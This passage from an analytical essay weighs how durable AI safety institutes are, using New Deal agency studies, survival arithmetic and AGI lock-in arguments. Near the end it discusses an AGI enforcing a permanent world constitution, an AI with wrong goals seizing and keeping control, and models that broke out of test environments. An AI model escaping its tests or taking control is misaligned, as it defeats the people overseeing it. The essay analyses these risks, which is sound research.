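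The effects of other design choices changed with age. Boin and colleagues found that New Deal bodies created outside any existing government organisation faced a higher risk for about the first five and a half years and a lower one later. Bodies with a board instead of a single head followed a similar pattern. Insulation from the executive protected bodies for about 14 years but endangered them afterwards. A statute that took the British institute out of its department might therefore help it in one way and expose it in another. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one group of American bodies from the 1930s, but it is a reason not to assume that more independence is always safer.

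The New Deal also offers a rough test of whether bodies founded in haste are shorter-lived. About 54% of its bodies lasted no more than 12 years, compared with 49% in Lewis's broader sample. The difference is small, and some of the New Deal bodies existed only to relieve unemployment that later disappeared. Haste therefore seems to have had little effect on how long bodies lasted, which is consistent with the AI cases, where speed is also a weak explanation for the reversals.

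Roosevelt's party, the Democrats, ended 83% of the New Deal bodies that closed. The Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress until the mid-1940s, so nobody else could have closed a body in its first decade. Still, parties evidently do abolish bodies they created, as Colorado's Democrats partly did.

None of these samples matches the AI bodies closely. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, so the American centre would probably have been excluded. The studies also count endings, while most of the changes to AI bodies were partial.

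### What survival so far can tell

No government has abolished the British institute, the American centre or the EU's AI Office. This is weaker evidence of durability than it seems. Suppose that researchers observe five such bodies for three years each, which gives 15 body-years. The probability that all five survive depends on the yearly chance of abolition:

2% a year: 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

10% a year: 0.90¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

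The survival of all five bodies is about 3.6 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the lower one now has a probability of about 78%. The evidence is even weaker for distinguishing between low rates. At 3.8% a year, the rate in Lewis's sample, the probability that all five survive is about 0.56, so the result favours 2% over 3.8% by only about 1.3 to 1.

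The calculation also assumes that the bodies survive or fail independently, which is not true of the AI bodies. In the extreme case, a single political decision would determine whether all five survived, and three years of observation would count as three body-years instead of 15. The probability of survival would then be 0.94 at the 2% rate and 0.73 at the 10% rate, so survival would favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Even with full independence, all five bodies would have to survive for about seven years before the evidence favoured 2% over 10% by 20 to 1. And if the risk rises for the first few years, as Carpenter and Lewis found, early survival is a poor guide to later survival.

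Reversals have been far more common than abolitions. Five of the eight cases in the table had a clear reversal, after a combined 85 months. The other three have gone a combined 66 months without one. That makes five first reversals in about 12.6 years of observation, or roughly 0.4 per case per year, which is about ten times the yearly rate at which Lewis's agencies ended. The two rates measure different events, and prominent institutions probably attract more interference than obscure ones. Still, checking only whether AI bodies exist would miss most of what governments have done to them.

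### Why early reversals fit two opposite futures

The high rate of reversal is consistent with the idea that the choices of 2023 will become entrenched. Theories of critical junctures predict that institutions are unusually open to choice for a short period and harder to change afterwards. In Pierson's urn, the early draws change the proportions a great deal and the later ones hardly at all. People who expect AI institutions to harden and people who think they will always be easy to change should therefore both expect many changes in the first few years.

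The events of the first three years therefore cannot show which of the two views is right. Supporters of either could keep explaining away events that don't fit, so a fair test needs predictions made in advance.

| Later observation | If the institutions are hardening | If they remain easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of reversals once the bodies are five to ten years old | Falls, even when governments change | Stays high, with peaks after elections |
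| The next US president from the other party | Keeps most of the centre's 2025 mission | Recasts the centre again |
| The EU's high-risk rules, due in December 2027 | Start on time, and companies that comply begin to defend them | Legislators postpone them again |
| Attempts to change the institutions | Often fail or end in small concessions | Usually succeed |

Failed attempts to change a body may be the most informative, because entrenchment becomes visible only when a government wants to get rid of a body and cannot. If nobody tries to change a body, change may be too difficult, or everyone may be satisfied with the body as it is. A testing institute that every government finds useful, for example, can last for decades without being entrenched.

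The observations could also show that the institutions became entrenched in their revised form. If later governments kept the narrower missions of 2025, that year would be the critical juncture rather than 2023, because it would have done more to determine what AI institutes do.

Older bodies show that entrenchment can protect an agency's existence without protecting all of its mission. Greasley and Hanretty describe Britain's Food Standards Agency, which a Labour government set up by statute in 2000 after a series of food scares. According to press reports, a new government considered abolishing it in 2010. The agency survived but lost its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the seller claims. When sellers were later caught passing off horse meat as beef, the national auditor linked the scandal to those changes.

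A public body is never completely safe from closure. The US Bureau of Mines had survived for eighty years, which made its closure unlikely in any given year. Yet a new Republican majority in Congress dismantled it within three months in 1995, according to Boin and colleagues. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

### Arguments about very long-term lock-in

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that institutions could soon become far more durable than any in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The philosopher William MacAskill develops its argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

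Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of society as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Under this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in. For example, if one country came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but many other futures would no longer be possible.

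The argument is that past regimes ended because leaders aged and died, their successors had different values, foreign powers intervened, people rebelled, or new technology upset the old order, and that AGI might remove these causes one by one. MacAskill's main example is a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. The government trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and gives it authority over military and police systems. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy it, and periodically reloads the original version to check that later versions have not drifted from their purpose.

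Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the other's AI systems. States can leave many of today's treaties by giving notice, but they might be unable to leave one enforced this way.

Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. For example, a government that is safe for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If each carried a 10% risk of failure, the government would have a 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of surviving all ten, and if the risk stayed at 10%, it would almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk halved each time, the chance of never falling would be about 81%. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers could reduce future risks fast enough,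 not just on whether they could hold power for a long time.

The most natural objection is that history has constantly changed, so the future probably will too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that change can end. The argument that it will end depends on the specific mechanisms, which nobody has been able to test.

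Supporters have acknowledged that the case for lock-in is speculative. Cold Takes had argued that this century could shape the very long-run future, and its post *Weak point in "most important century"* named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case. The post said the discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues have since made a much fuller argument, but it is not evidence that such a system would work.

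The example also assumes that developers can give an AGI a precise goal and keep that goal from changing. Current methods are not that reliable, as the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 showed. Even if developers failed, an AI with the wrong goals could still take control and keep it, which MacAskill also counts as a lasting effect of choices made now.

Another reply is that many people would not want to lock anything in. MacAskill cites a long history of religious persecution and political purges as evidence that those in power often try to entrench themselves and their beliefs. These examples show that some rulers will try, and one success might be enough, but not that such attempts usually last. Of the regimes MacAskill mentions, Hitler's fell after 12 years and Pol Pot's after less than four.

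Evidence about small public bodies has only limited bearing on how long institutions would last after AGI. The people who ran the agencies Lewis studied and the New Deal bodies retired, lost elections and changed their minds. AGI is supposed to remove those sources of change, so the rate at which institutions end could fall from 2% or 4% a year in the twentieth century to near zero later.

The AI cases are more relevant to the first stage of escape velocity, when rulers would still depend on ordinary politics. The founders of 2023 did badly at this stage. Biden's administration lost control of the American institute within a year of appointing its first director, and Congress had declined to protect it. British ministers did not try to entrench theirs. But these failures are weak evidence about what a determined ruler with control of advanced AI could do, because the founders were setting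 up testing units and had much less at stake than a government trying to keep itself in power.

MacAskill cites a forecast of a 77% chance that AGI will arrive by 2045. If it arrives while these bodies are still young, their condition at that time may matter more than how long they would otherwise have lasted.

Governments have changed AI bodies easily, which might even make lock-in more likely. Outside testing, incident reports and audits are some of the ways the public could discover that a company or government was using AI to make its power permanent. An administration that can redirect a testing body or stop its publications with an instruction faces one less obstacle to doing this.
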